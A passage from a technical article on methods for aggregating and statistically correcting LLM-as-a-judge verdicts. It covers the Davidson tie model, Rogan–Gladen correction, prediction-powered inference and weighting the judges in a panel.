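Subtracting *p*<sub>−</sub> from both sides leaves *p*<sub>0</sub> + *p*<sub>−</sub> < *p*<sub>+</sub>. The three probabilities add up to 1, so the left side is 1 − *p*<sub>+</sub>, and the condition becomes *p*<sub>+</sub> > ½. By the same argument, "second better" requires *p*<sub>−</sub> > ½. If neither *p*<sub>+</sub> nor *p*<sub>−</sub> exceeds ½, the verdict is a tie.

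The verdict is the median of the predicted distribution, so it can be a tie even when the model gives a tie a low probability. If "first better" has a probability of 0.48, "second better" 0.47 and a tie 0.05, the rule returns a tie, because naming either winner carries a nearly even chance of a complete reversal. An evaluator who wanted the highest accuracy, with all mistakes counting equally, would choose the most probable label, here "first better".

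In the model, the first answer wins when e<sup>*u*</sup> − e<sup>−*u*</sup> > e<sup>η</sup>. The left side is positive only if *u* is positive, and Dadkhahi and colleagues restrict β to positive values, so the first answer can win only if it has more votes than the second. The fitted aggregator therefore can't reverse the judge's preference, whatever labels it is fitted to. It can only choose the answer with more votes or return a tie, and the three parameters determine which.

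### Fitting with DRPS

Dadkhahi and colleagues choose the parameters by minimising DRPS, which changes smoothly, using L-BFGS-B with a few random restarts. Minimising MAE on the calibration set directly would not work with a gradient-based optimiser like this one. A slight change in β shifts every probability a little but leaves most verdicts unchanged, so MAE stays flat until an item's verdict changes, then jumps.

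DRPS compares cumulative probabilities. With the labels in the order −1, 0, +1, there are two of them: the probability of −1, and the probability of −1 or 0. The score is the sum of the squared gaps between these and what happened. Since the probability of −1 or 0 is 1 − *p*<sub>+</sub>, the score for one item can be written as

DRPS = (*p*<sub>−</sub> − *y*<sub>−</sub>)² + (*p*<sub>+</sub> − *y*<sub>+</sub>)²,

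where *y*<sub>−</sub> is 1 if the label is "second better" and 0 otherwise, and *y*<sub>+</sub> is the same for "first better". This form shows why the score suits the decision rule. The rule depends only on whether *p*<sub>+</sub> or *p*<sub>−</sub> exceeds one half, and DRPS measures the squared error of exactly those two probabilities. It is also strictly proper in Gneiting and Raftery's sense, because each squared term has its lowest expected value at the true probability.

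For the 7–1–4 tally, the translation fit gave probabilities of 0.556 that the first translation is better, 0.075 that the two are tied and 0.369 that the second is better. The DRPS is 0.33 if the label favours the first translation, 0.45 if it is a tie and 0.71 if it favours the second. DRPS therefore penalises a reversal most, whereas log loss penalised the tie most.

*The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation of the scoringrules software library, gives a formula for the continuous version of the DRPS that also holds for three labels. The score equals the average absolute error of a label drawn at random from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two such draws. If the first translation is better, this is 0.81 − 0.48 = 0.33. A forecast that puts all its probability on one label has no spread, so its DRPS is the absolute error of that label.

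The paper's introduction refers to fitting by maximum likelihood, but its algorithm minimises DRPS. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) explains that maximum likelihood is the same as minimising log loss. With unlimited data and a model of the correct form, both methods would find the same parameters, but with 50 labels they generally won't. If the model is only an approximation, minimising different proper scores can give different parameters even with unlimited data.

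Log loss has no upper limit, so a single label that the model considered very unlikely can pull the whole fit towards it. For example, a label to which the model gave a probability of 1 per cent adds 4.6 to the total. DRPS never exceeds 2 for any item, which makes the fit less sensitive to a labelling mistake.

In return, log loss makes the average predicted probability of a tie equal to the share of ties among the calibration labels, unless the optimiser stops at a bound. This follows from setting the derivative with respect to η<sub>0</sub> to zero. DRPS doesn't guarantee this, and the two appear to differ in the Chinese-to-English fit. Under its average parameters, the predicted chance of a tie is at most 19 per cent for any tally and far lower for most, although 18 per cent of the labels are ties. The verdicts may still be good, since they depend on the other two probabilities, but *p*<sub>0</sub>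 needs checking before an evaluator relies on it as a forecast. Dadkhahi and colleagues don't compare fits made with the two losses.

### Twelve votes under two fits

The average fitted values are β = 0.87, e<sup>η<sub>0</sub></sup> = 0.47 and γ = 0.56 for Chinese-to-English translation, and β = 2.07, e<sup>η<sub>0</sub></sup> = 653.6 and γ = 1.63 for the mathematics answers. For the tally 7–1–4, the two features are the same under both fits:

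*s* = ½ ln(8/5) = 0.235 and *t* = ln(2/13) = −1.872.

The translation fit gives *u* = 0.87 × 0.235 = 0.204. The two sides therefore have weights e<sup>0.204</sup> = 1.227 and e<sup>−0.204</sup> = 0.815, and a tie has weight 0.47 × (2/13)<sup>0.56</sup> = 0.165. The weights add up to 2.207, and 1.227 / 2.207 = 0.556, which is just enough to name the first translation.

In the mathematics fit, the larger β widens the gap between the two sides' weights, which become 1.627 and 0.615. But a tie has a weight of 653.6 × (2/13)<sup>1.63</sup> = 30.9, so its probability is 0.932.

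The table shows how the two fits' predictions differ on other vote tallies. Each cell lists the probabilities of "first better", a tie and "second better", followed by the verdict.

| Votes (first–tie–second) | Translation fit | Mathematics fit |
|---|---|---|
| 6–1–5 | 0.493, 0.076, 0.431: tie | 0.036, 0.939, 0.026: tie |
| 7–1–4 | 0.556, 0.075, 0.369: first better | 0.049, 0.932, 0.019: tie |
| 11–0–1 | 0.793, 0.041, 0.167: first better | 0.386, 0.604, 0.009: tie |
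| 12–0–0 | 0.874, 0.032, 0.094: first better | 0.586, 0.411, 0.003: first better |
| 1–11–0 | 0.532, 0.177, 0.291: first better | 0.004, 0.996, 0.001: tie |

Twelve votes can produce 91 different tallies. Under the mathematics fit, 89 of them lead to a tie, and only a unanimous vote for one side produces a winner. This can still be useful if the judge is usually unanimous when one answer is right and the other wrong, and divided when both are wrong. Under the translation fit, only 17 tallies lead to a tie, and a single vote for one side can outweigh 11 tie votes. The main translation prompt made a tie the default, so a tie vote carries little information, while a vote for either side means the judge found a clear difference.

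The table only illustrates how the formula works. Its values are averages over 20 random splits. The individual fits varied widely between splits, and the averaged parameters may behave differently from all of them. Dadkhahi and colleagues also don't state how many votes per item they used for those fits, which matters because both features depend on *n*. With four votes instead of 12, the same mathematics values would give a tie a probability of 0.90 even when all four votes agreed, so the aggregator could never name a winner. An evaluator who changes the number of votes has to fit the parameters again.

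### Eight tasks and three judges

Dadkhahi and colleagues tested the method on two sets of translations and six sets of chatbot answers. The translations come from a 2023 machine translation competition and comprise 1,835 Chinese-to-English pairs and 510 English-to-German pairs. Their reference label is the majority vote of six human ratings.

The six other sets come from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). Factuality tests whether a judge detects factual errors, Precise IF tests whether it checks that an answer follows exact instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", and Focus tests whether it prefers an answer that stays on topic. Math and Safety test what their names suggest. Ties has questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

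In every set except Ties, Malik and colleagues supply one acceptable answer and three unacceptable ones for each question. Dadkhahi and colleagues formed all six possible pairs of these answers and labelled the three pairs with two unacceptable answers as ties, so about half the labels in these five sets are ties by construction. They drew 1,000 pairs from each of these sets except Precise IF, whose 160 questions yield only 960.

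They compared the fitted aggregator with seven alternatives. The first is majority vote. Two others use the probabilities that the judge assigned to its own text. Soft self-consistency scores each verdict by their minimum, mean or product, and confidence-informed self-consistency uses them to weight the votes. Another two give the collected runs back to the model, which either selects the most consistent reply (universal self-consistency) or writes a new one (generative self-aggregation). The last two use only two votes at temperature zero, one in each order, and one of these methods also includes the calibration labels in the prompt as examples.

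The main results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge and are averages over 100 random splits, each using 5 per cent of the items for calibration. The "best other rule" is the best of the four rules that use probabilities or another call to the model.

| Task | Tie labels | MAE: majority, 12 votes | MAE: best other rule, 12 votes | MAE: fitted, 4 votes | MAE: fitted, 12 votes | Accuracy, 12 votes: majority → fitted |
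|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 24% | 0.648 | 0.652 | 0.591 | 0.588 | 46.7% → 51.6% |
| Chinese–English | 18% | 0.527 | 0.505 | 0.506 | 0.497 | 53.9% → 60.7% |
| Factuality | 53% | 0.647 | 0.573 | 0.487 | 0.451 | 42.4% → 56.6% |
| Focus | 50% | 0.403 | 0.370 | 0.332 | 0.287 | 62.6% → 72.5% |
| Math | 50% | 0.384 | 0.372 | 0.306 | 0.285 | 63.5% → 72.3% |
| Precise IF | 50% | 0.552 | 0.524 | 0.451 | 0.414 | 53.0% → 60.5% |
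| Safety | 50% | 0.402 | 0.405 | 0.319 | 0.285 | 63.0% → 72.3% |
| Ties | 72% | 0.158 | 0.165 | 0.094 | 0.081 | 84.2% → 91.8% |

The fitted aggregator had the lowest error and the highest accuracy on all eight tasks. With four votes, it had a lower error than majority vote with 12, so fitting it to a few dozen labels reduced error more than tripling the number of calls to the judge. Its error fell little after 12 votes. In a separate comparison, it agreed with the consensus of the other raters more often than seven of eight human raters did.

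Fitting also helped the other two judges. With 12 votes, it lowered MAE on the six RewardBench 2 sets by 0.077 to 0.190 for gpt-oss-120b and by 0.092 to 0.206 for Qwen3-next-80b. Majority vote did worse with 12 votes than with four for all three judges on all six sets.

The advantage is much smaller where ties are rarer. On Chinese-to-English translation, universal self-consistency came within 0.008 of the fitted aggregator without labels. This gap is smaller than some of the discrepancies within the paper, which lists the fitted aggregator's MAE for Precise IF with Gemini and 12 votes as 0.414, 0.421 and 0.431 in three different tables.

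The comparison was also uneven. Of the alternatives, only the prompt with examples used labels, so the others couldn't be adjusted to how common ties were. A fairer comparison would include a rule with a single fitted number, such as a minimum lead below which the verdict is a tie. Dadkhahi and colleagues didn't test one, so their results show that a little information from labels helps a great deal, but not that a Davidson model is needed to use it.

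### Temperature and answer order

The method needs runs that can disagree. The main experiments used a temperature of 0.5, and Dadkhahi and colleagues repeated the six RewardBench 2 tests at four other temperatures between 0.1 and 0.9. Low temperatures usually did somewhat worse. On Safety with four votes, for example, MAE was 0.349 at 0.1 and 0.319 at 0.5. The researchers attribute this to runs at a low temperature following similar reasoning, so that 12 votes contain little more information than one. But the effect was small and irregular. On Math with 12 votes, MAE was between 0.279 and 0.285 at every temperature. No temperature between 0.5 and 0.9 was consistently best across the tests.

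Splitting the votes evenly between the two answer orders also reduced error. With 12 votes on each English-to-German pair, MAE was 0.581 when the judge always saw the translations in the original order, 0.579 when it always saw them reversed, and 0.552 with six votes in each order. For Chinese to English, the figures were 0.535, 0.533 and 0.527. The paper doesn't say which aggregator this test used. The 0.527 matches the main result for majority vote, but the 0.552 matches neither majority vote nor the fitted aggregator, so the figures from this test are comparable only with each other.

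### What the extra ties cost

Since the fitted aggregator can't reverse a preference, it can improve only by changing when it declares a tie instead of a winner. For two of the tasks, Dadkhahi and colleagues also report how often each verdict coincided with each label. The counts below combine both directions of preference and are averages over 20 splits.

| Outcome | Factuality: majority | Factuality: fitted | Chinese–English: majority | Chinese–English: fitted |
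|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named the right winner | 359 | 149 | 686 | 842 |
| Named the wrong winner | 66 | 14 | 115 | 173 |
| Returned a tie, but there was a winner | 16 | 278 | 596 | 380 |
| Named a winner, but the label was a tie | 458 | 125 | 79 | 135 |
| Correctly returned a tie | 39 | 371 | 239 | 183 |

On Factuality, nearly all of the improvement comes from pairs labelled as ties, where the number of correct verdicts rose from 39 to 371. On pairs with a winner, the fitted aggregator found the better answer in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 81 per cent for majority vote, but it made only 14 reversals instead of 66. Its overall MAE of 0.451 is only slightly below the 0.467 that calling every pair a tie would give.

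In the translation set, fitting instead reduced the share of pairs called ties, from about 49 per cent under majority vote to 33 per cent. The fitted aggregator picked the right translation in 156 more pairs than majority vote did, but it also reversed the human preference in 58 more and correctly identified 56 fewer ties.

Whether the Factuality trade-off is worthwhile depends on how the verdicts are used. Reporting how often two chatbots give equally good answers requires correct ties, but anyone who uses the verdicts to select the better of two answers loses more than half of the correct selections. An evaluator using one of Zhao and colleagues' strict prompts has much the same problem, because the ties hide real differences in quality.

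MAE gives the same penalty for calling a tie when one answer is better as for naming a winner when the answers are tied, but the fitted probabilities can be used with other penalties without new labels. Suppose the penalty for missing a winner is 2 instead of 1. For the 11–0–1 tally under the mathematics fit, a tie then has an expected loss of 2 × (0.386 + 0.009) = 0.79, while naming the first answer still has an expected loss of 0.604 + 2 × 0.009 = 0.62. The verdict changes from a tie to "first better" without refitting the three parameters.

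## Correcting the average instead of the verdicts

Benchmark scores, win rates and rates of harmful replies are all averages. If most users of judges want such averages, for example to decide whether to switch to a new chatbot, human labels should be used to correct the average, and the individual verdicts can stay as they are. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) takes this position, correcting the judge's bias statistically instead of building a better judge.

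### From the observed rate to the true rate

The standard correction comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to judges that mark each answer as correct or incorrect. The correction requires only the judge's sensitivity (the share of correct answers it accepts) and specificity (the share of incorrect answers it rejects).

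Suppose a share θ of a model's answers is correct. The judge accepts some of these and also some of the incorrect ones, so the observed rate, the share of all answers that it accepts, is

observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 grades 1,000 answers, of which 600 are correct. It accepts 540 of the correct answers and 120 of the 400 incorrect ones, so the observed rate is 0.66. The formula corrects this to (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.6 = 0.60.

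For this judge, the observed rate is correct only when the true rate is 75 per cent. The judge then wrongly rejects 75 of every 1,000 answers and wrongly accepts another 75, so the errors cancel. When the true rate is lower, the observed rate is too high, and when it is higher, the observed rate is too low. A model that is right 40 per cent of the time appears to be right 54 per cent of the time, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time appears to be right 84 per cent of the time. The judge shrinks every difference between models to 60 per cent of its true size, so a reported improvement of three points may be a real improvement of five.

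Sensitivity and specificity are not enough to describe a judge that can also call a tie, so Lee and colleagues replace them with a table that gives the probability of each verdict for each true label. With three labels, the table has six free entries, and the evaluator needs enough examples with each true label to estimate them. In a simulation with six grades of conference review and 200 labelled items, a judge that avoided extreme grades gave 312 papers a "weak accept" when the true number was 250. The correction lowered the estimate to 265.

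### Why the interval widens

The evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, so the corrected rate remains uncertain even if the judge rates millions of answers. Lee and colleagues report it with a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. Apart from some adjustments for small samples, the interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, and the squared standard error is

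[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *q*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + θ² *q*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>)/*m*<sub>1</sub>] / (*q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> − 1)².

Here *p* is the observed rate among *n* judged answers, *q*<sub>1</sub> is the sensitivity, *q*<sub>0</sub> is the specificity, and the calibration set has *m*<sub>1</sub> correct and *m*<sub>0</sub> incorrect answers. Judging more answers shrinks only the first term.

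With 1,000 judged answers and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the judge in the example gives 0.60 ± 0.10. Its denominator is 0.6² = 0.36. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, the denominator falls to 0.2² = 0.04 and the interval widens to 0.60 ± 0.38, which is nearly useless. If they add up to 1, the denominator is zero. Such a judge accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often, so its observed rate contains no information about the true rate.

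Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than 0.1. But the example uses the same sensitivity and specificity (0.9 and 0.7) with an observed rate of 0.3, which corrects to a true rate of zero. The method then cuts off the half of the interval below zero. At a true rate of 0.6, 200 labels give an interval about 0.17 wide, even with unlimited judged answers.

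The evaluator could also ignore the judge and average the human labels. Labelling 200 randomly chosen answers would give 0.60 ± 0.07, which is more precise than the corrected judge. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats labels alone, assuming unlimited judged answers. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 0.85. At 0.9, the correction wins only for true rates between 0.17 and 0.83. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. None met the condition, although the stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came closer. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons.

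### Prediction-powered inference

Rogan and Gladen's formula does worse than plain labelling because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It doesn't use the share of labelled answers that are correct, which is itself an estimate of the true share.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the judge's acceptance rate on the unlabelled answers and subtracts the average gap between judge and humans on the labelled ones. Suppose the judge accepts 66 per cent of the unlabelled answers. On the labelled answers, it accepts 68 per cent and humans accept 62 per cent, a gap of 6 points. The estimate is then 66 − 6 = 60 per cent. The same subtraction works for scores on a scale. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, as long as the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers under evaluation.

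A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge counts:

estimate = human average on labelled answers + λ × (observed rate on unlabelled answers − observed rate on labelled answers).

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it is the average of the human labels. The evaluator calculates the λ that minimises the variance of the estimate. If the judge is close to guessing, this λ is close to zero, so a bad judge does little harm to the estimate.

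*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods for yes-or-no verdicts. It proves that in large samples PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than guessing, and that no method can beat PPI++ with the best λ. The table applies the paper's formulas to a true rate of 60 per cent, with 200 randomly chosen answers that have human labels and 1,000 more that have only the judge's verdicts. Each figure is half the width of the 95 per cent interval, in percentage points.

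| Sensitivity and specificity | Labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 6.8 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 6.8 | 9.9 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 6.8 | 37 | 9.2 | 6.7 |

In the middle row, an evaluator without a judge would need about 294 labels to match PPI++, so the 1,000 verdicts are worth 94 extra labels. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that even with unlimited verdicts, a judge can multiply the effective number of labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between its verdicts and the human labels. For the judge in the middle row, this limit is 1.6. Dorner and colleagues prove that it can't exceed 2 when the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it judges, which is often the case with newly released models. In their experiments, it exceeded 2 only when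 the best models of the time judged much weaker ones.

Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They used 10 per cent of the votes as labels, or 41 to 49 for each pair of models. The 90 per cent intervals were on average 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen, 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI and 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++. The usual textbook interval, calculated from those labels alone, would be narrower than all of these, at about 0.23 to 0.26, so the judges seem to have added nothing on these data. Chen and colleagues don't include that comparison.

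For judges that give scores, a method from Chen and colleagues can be more precise than PPI++. They estimate the average human score that goes with each judge score and use it as the prediction for every answer with that judge score. They then average the predictions over all answers and add the average error that remains on the labelled ones. This gave narrower intervals than PPI++ in a simulation where the judge's grades were 1, 2 and 3 but the true quality of the top group was much higher than 3. The probabilities from a fitted aggregator, such as the Davidson model, could also serve as the predictions. An evaluator can therefore fit an aggregator and still correct the average, as long as the two steps use separate labels.

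Rogan–Gladen has one advantage over PPI when the labelled answers aren't a random sample of those under evaluation. Suppose an evaluator reuses old labels for answers that were 75 per cent correct, where the errors of the judge with rates of 0.9 and 0.7 cancel out. A new model is right only half the time, and the judge accepts 60 per cent of its answers. PPI finds no gap between the judge's average and the old labels, so it makes no correction and reports 60 per cent. Rogan–Gladen gives (0.60 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 50 per cent, which is correct. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses five real datasets but chooses the labelled items at random, so its tests can't reveal this weakness of PPI.

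PPI++ is therefore the better choice for an evaluator who can label a random sample of the new model's answers. An evaluator who has only old labels can use Rogan–Gladen if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for the new answers as for the old ones.

### Fourteen judges and 366 student programs

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) reuse old labels on a larger scale. They had 14 language models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged whether each piece of feedback, including its own, was valid. Human annotators checked all the feedback from six of the models and found that the valid share ranged from 86.5 per cent for GPT-4 to 95.4 per cent for Claude 3 Opus.

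Most of the judges had a sensitivity above 96 per cent but a specificity below 25 per cent, so they approved nearly everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest specificity, 53.5 per cent, and the lowest sensitivity, 83.8 per cent. About a quarter of the invalid feedback was approved by all 14 judges. Ordinary accuracy hides this weakness because only about 7.5 per cent of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would be right more than 92 per cent of the time.

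For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25, the denominator of the correction is only 0.21 before squaring. Such a judge would approve 93.2 per cent of GPT-4's feedback and 95.0 per cent of Claude 3 Opus's, a difference of less than two points when the true difference is nearly nine.

Voting helped somewhat. When Jain and colleagues counted feedback as valid if at least eight of the 14 judges approved it, the largest error in the estimated rate for any of the six annotated models was 14.8 points. Missing votes caused much of this error. The researchers couldn't use 9.7 per cent of the judges' outputs, for example because a judge had misquoted the feedback, and each missing vote made it harder to reach eight approvals. After they repaired most of these outputs, the largest error fell to 4.8 points.

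Their minority veto instead rejects feedback when at least four judges call it invalid, so a missing vote has little effect. The largest error after the repairs was 2.8 points.

The veto estimates the share of valid feedback closely but misses most of the invalid feedback. It had a sensitivity of 95.5 per cent and a specificity of 30.9 per cent. Out of 1,000 pieces of feedback, of which 925 are valid, a rule with these rates rejects 42 valid pieces and 23 invalid ones, so nearly two-thirds of the feedback a teacher filtered out with it would be valid. It also accepts 52 invalid pieces, which roughly offset the 42 valid ones it rejects, so it accepts 93.5 per cent of the feedback, only one percentage point more than the share that is valid.

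Jain and colleagues' second method is a regression that estimates the judges' error rates and the models' true rates together. It uses the same equation as Rogan–Gladen. If a share *g<sub>i</sub>* of model *i*'s feedback is valid, judge *j* should approve a share

*g<sub>i</sub>* × sensitivity<sub>*j*</sub> + (1 − *g<sub>i</sub>*) × (1 − specificity<sub>*j*</sub>).

The 14 models and 14 judges give 196 observed approval rates. The regression uses these to estimate 42 numbers: the share of valid feedback for each model, and the sensitivity and specificity of each judge. The optimiser L-BFGS-B, run from ten starting points, searches for the values that best reproduce the observed rates.

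The table alone can't determine the answer, because an approval rate of 95 per cent could mean that the feedback is good or that the judge is lenient. The loss therefore also includes penalties for departing from the values known from human labels, with a weight of 2 for the shares of valid feedback, 1 for the judges' sensitivities and 10 for their specificities.

Jain and colleagues tested the regression by giving it the labels for some of the six annotated models and measuring the largest error among the rest. They averaged this error over every possible choice of models. It was 15.8 points without labels. With labels for one model, it was about the same as for the best voting rule, and with labels for five, it was 1.2 points.

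### How much better than voting

The figures of 15.8 and 1.2 points don't measure quite the same thing. The first is the largest of six errors. The second uses five annotated models, which leaves only one for testing, so the "maximum" is a single error, averaged over the six choices of which model to leave out. If all the errors came from the same normal distribution, the largest of six would on average be about twice as big as a single one. That alone could explain most of the difference between the regression's 1.2 points and the veto's 2.8.

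A fairer comparison still favours the regression. Jain and colleagues report that with five annotated models, the regression's largest error across six results was smaller than the best voting rule's largest error, which was 4.4 points in that comparison.

However, the labels can give fairly accurate estimates without any judge. Five of the six annotated models had between 92.8 and 95.4 per cent valid feedback. Guessing that each model matches the median of the other five gives an average error of 1.8 points, not much worse than the 1.2 points with the judges. The guess is 6.6 points too high for GPT-4, so the judges probably helped mainly by detecting that GPT-4's feedback was worse than the rest. Because there was only one such model, this is little evidence that the method would detect another.

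Some of the settings may also have been tuned on the test data. Jain and colleagues chose the weights 2, 1 and 10 by grid search because they "yielded the best results", but they don't say which models they searched on, and only six had labels. They acknowledge that choosing the veto's threshold of four also requires labels, and the error of 2.8 points was measured on the same six models. Both methods would probably do somewhat worse on a seventh annotated model.

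Annotators spent about 200 person-hours labelling roughly 5,000 pieces of feedback from five of the models, or a little over two minutes each (the labels for GPT-4 already existed). At that speed, an evaluator could label 290 randomly chosen pieces of a new model's feedback in about 11 hours. If 93 per cent of the model's feedback is valid, an estimate from that sample would be off by about 1.2 points on average, the same as the regression's, and would not require any judges. The 200 hours would therefore save time only after about 17 new models on the same task, and only if the judges' error rates stayed the same for all of them.

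### Error rates that depend on the model judged

Jain and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and their figures suggest that it fails. If the veto had a sensitivity of 95.5 per cent and a specificity of 30.9 per cent for every model, it would accept 91.9 per cent of GPT-4's feedback, 5.4 points more than the true share, but the largest error they report is 2.8 points. Unless the figures come from different versions of the data, the veto's error rates for GPT-4 must have differed from its overall rates.

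*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tests the assumption directly. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. A third of the questions formed the calibration set.

On the biology questions, the judge Mistral Large accepted 98.8 per cent of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6 per cent of Gemma's. Its specificity was 0.395 for Qwen and 0.348 for Gemma. An evaluator who had labels only for Qwen would apply Qwen's rates to both models. The judge accepted 69.9 per cent of Gemma's test answers, which these rates correct to

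(0.699 + 0.395 − 1) / (0.988 + 0.395 − 1) = 0.25,

although Gemma was actually right 76.6 per cent of the time.

The table shows how this affects Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. The corrected estimates have 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 | −4.6 |
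| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates, twice as many labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate labels, same total number | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the shared correction more than doubled the judge's mistake and gave it an interval that implied high confidence. A shared correction uses the same error rates for both models, so the specificity in the numerator cancels out and the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Because this divisor is positive, the correction can't change the sign of the difference, and the models stay in the order the uncorrected judge ranked them.

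Switching to PPI++ doesn't help if the labels still come from only one model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* proves that PPI++ is then unbiased only when λ = 1 / (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which turns it into Rogan–Gladen. With labels for both models, PPI++ got the direction of the difference right in biology but overestimated its size, and its interval missed the true value.

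The size of the error depends on which rate differs. If a judge's sensitivity for a new model differs from the value in the correction by Δ<sub>1</sub> and its specificity by Δ<sub>0</sub>, the corrected rate is wrong by

[θ × Δ<sub>1</sub> − (1 − θ) × Δ<sub>0</sub>] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

where the denominator uses the old rates. Consider one of Jain and colleagues' typical judges, with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25, and a new model with 93 per cent valid feedback. If the judge's sensitivity for this model is 0.94 instead, the estimate will be 0.93 × 0.02 / 0.21, or about nine points, too low. A two-point drop in specificity would make it less than one point too high. Using 14 judges can average out such differences if they go in different directions, but not if all the judges find the new model's feedback harder to assess.

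One reason to expect the same direction is that a judge relying on its own knowledge tends to reject correct answers to questions it would get wrong itself, and a better model gives more of these answers. Dorner and colleagues prove an extreme case. If several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right whenever the judge is right, then scoring them against the judge's answers ranks them in reverse order of accuracy. An evaluator who applies old error rates to a new, stronger model therefore risks underrating it.

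Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups of answers, such as short and long ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also allows the rates to vary between groups. This can work if the evaluator knows which features of the answers affect the judge.

A more direct check compares the judge's sensitivity plus specificity for the two models, with a confidence interval for the difference. In biology, the interval clearly excluded zero, so the evaluator would have seen the problem. In mathematics, it included zero, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead when the models were practically equal. The check also requires labels for the new model. If these come from a random sample of its answers, the evaluator can use them for PPI++ and doesn't need to assume shared error rates.

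## How flexible the aggregator of a panel should be

The Davidson model needs only three parameters because all the votes come from one judge, so it doesn't matter which run produced which vote. In a panel it does matter who voted which way, because judges differ in accuracy, some make the same mistakes, and some may be reliable on only one kind of question. An aggregator can account for all of these differences, but each one adds parameters that the evaluator has to estimate from the same few labels.

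*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues that an evaluator with labels should keep even the weak judges and calibrate the panel's combined verdict. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao) finds that adding a judge can make the result worse, depending on how the aggregator uses that judge's votes.

### One weight per judge

If the judges err independently, and good and bad answers are equally common, the best weight for a judge that is right with probability *a* is ln[*a*/(1 − *a*)]. Adding the weights of the judges that accept an answer and subtracting the weights of those that reject it gives the log-odds that the answer is good.

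In the earlier example of three judges, the judge that is right 90 per cent of the time has a weight of 2.20 and the two that are right 60 per cent of the time have weights of 0.41 each, so the first outvotes the other two. A judge that guesses at random has a weight of zero. A judge that is right only 30 per cent of the time has a weight of −0.85, so its votes count in reverse and it is as useful as a judge that is right 70 per cent of the time.

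The evaluator has to estimate these accuracies from labels. If a judge was right on *c* of *n* labelled items, Li gives it a weight of ln[(*c* + 1)/(*n* − *c* + 1)]. A judge that was right on 35 of 50 items gets a weight of ln(36/16) = 0.81.

These weights can be badly wrong when judges share errors. Suppose three judges with 70 per cent accuracy always vote alike and reject an answer, while an independent judge with 85 per cent accuracy accepts it. The weights add up to about −0.8, or a 31 per cent chance that the answer is good. Since the three judges always vote alike, their rejections should count as one vote, which gives about +0.9, or 71 per cent. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, from Amazon, proves that if a hidden factor influences several judges, rules that assume independence can remain worse than the best possible rule however many judges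 join the panel. Its method, which models the dependence between judges, outperformed the classical rules on three datasets.

A simpler remedy is to fit all the weights together by logistic regression of the labels on the votes, a method called stacking. Three identical judges predict the labels no better than one, so the regression gives them roughly one judge's weight in total.

### Calibrating the combined score

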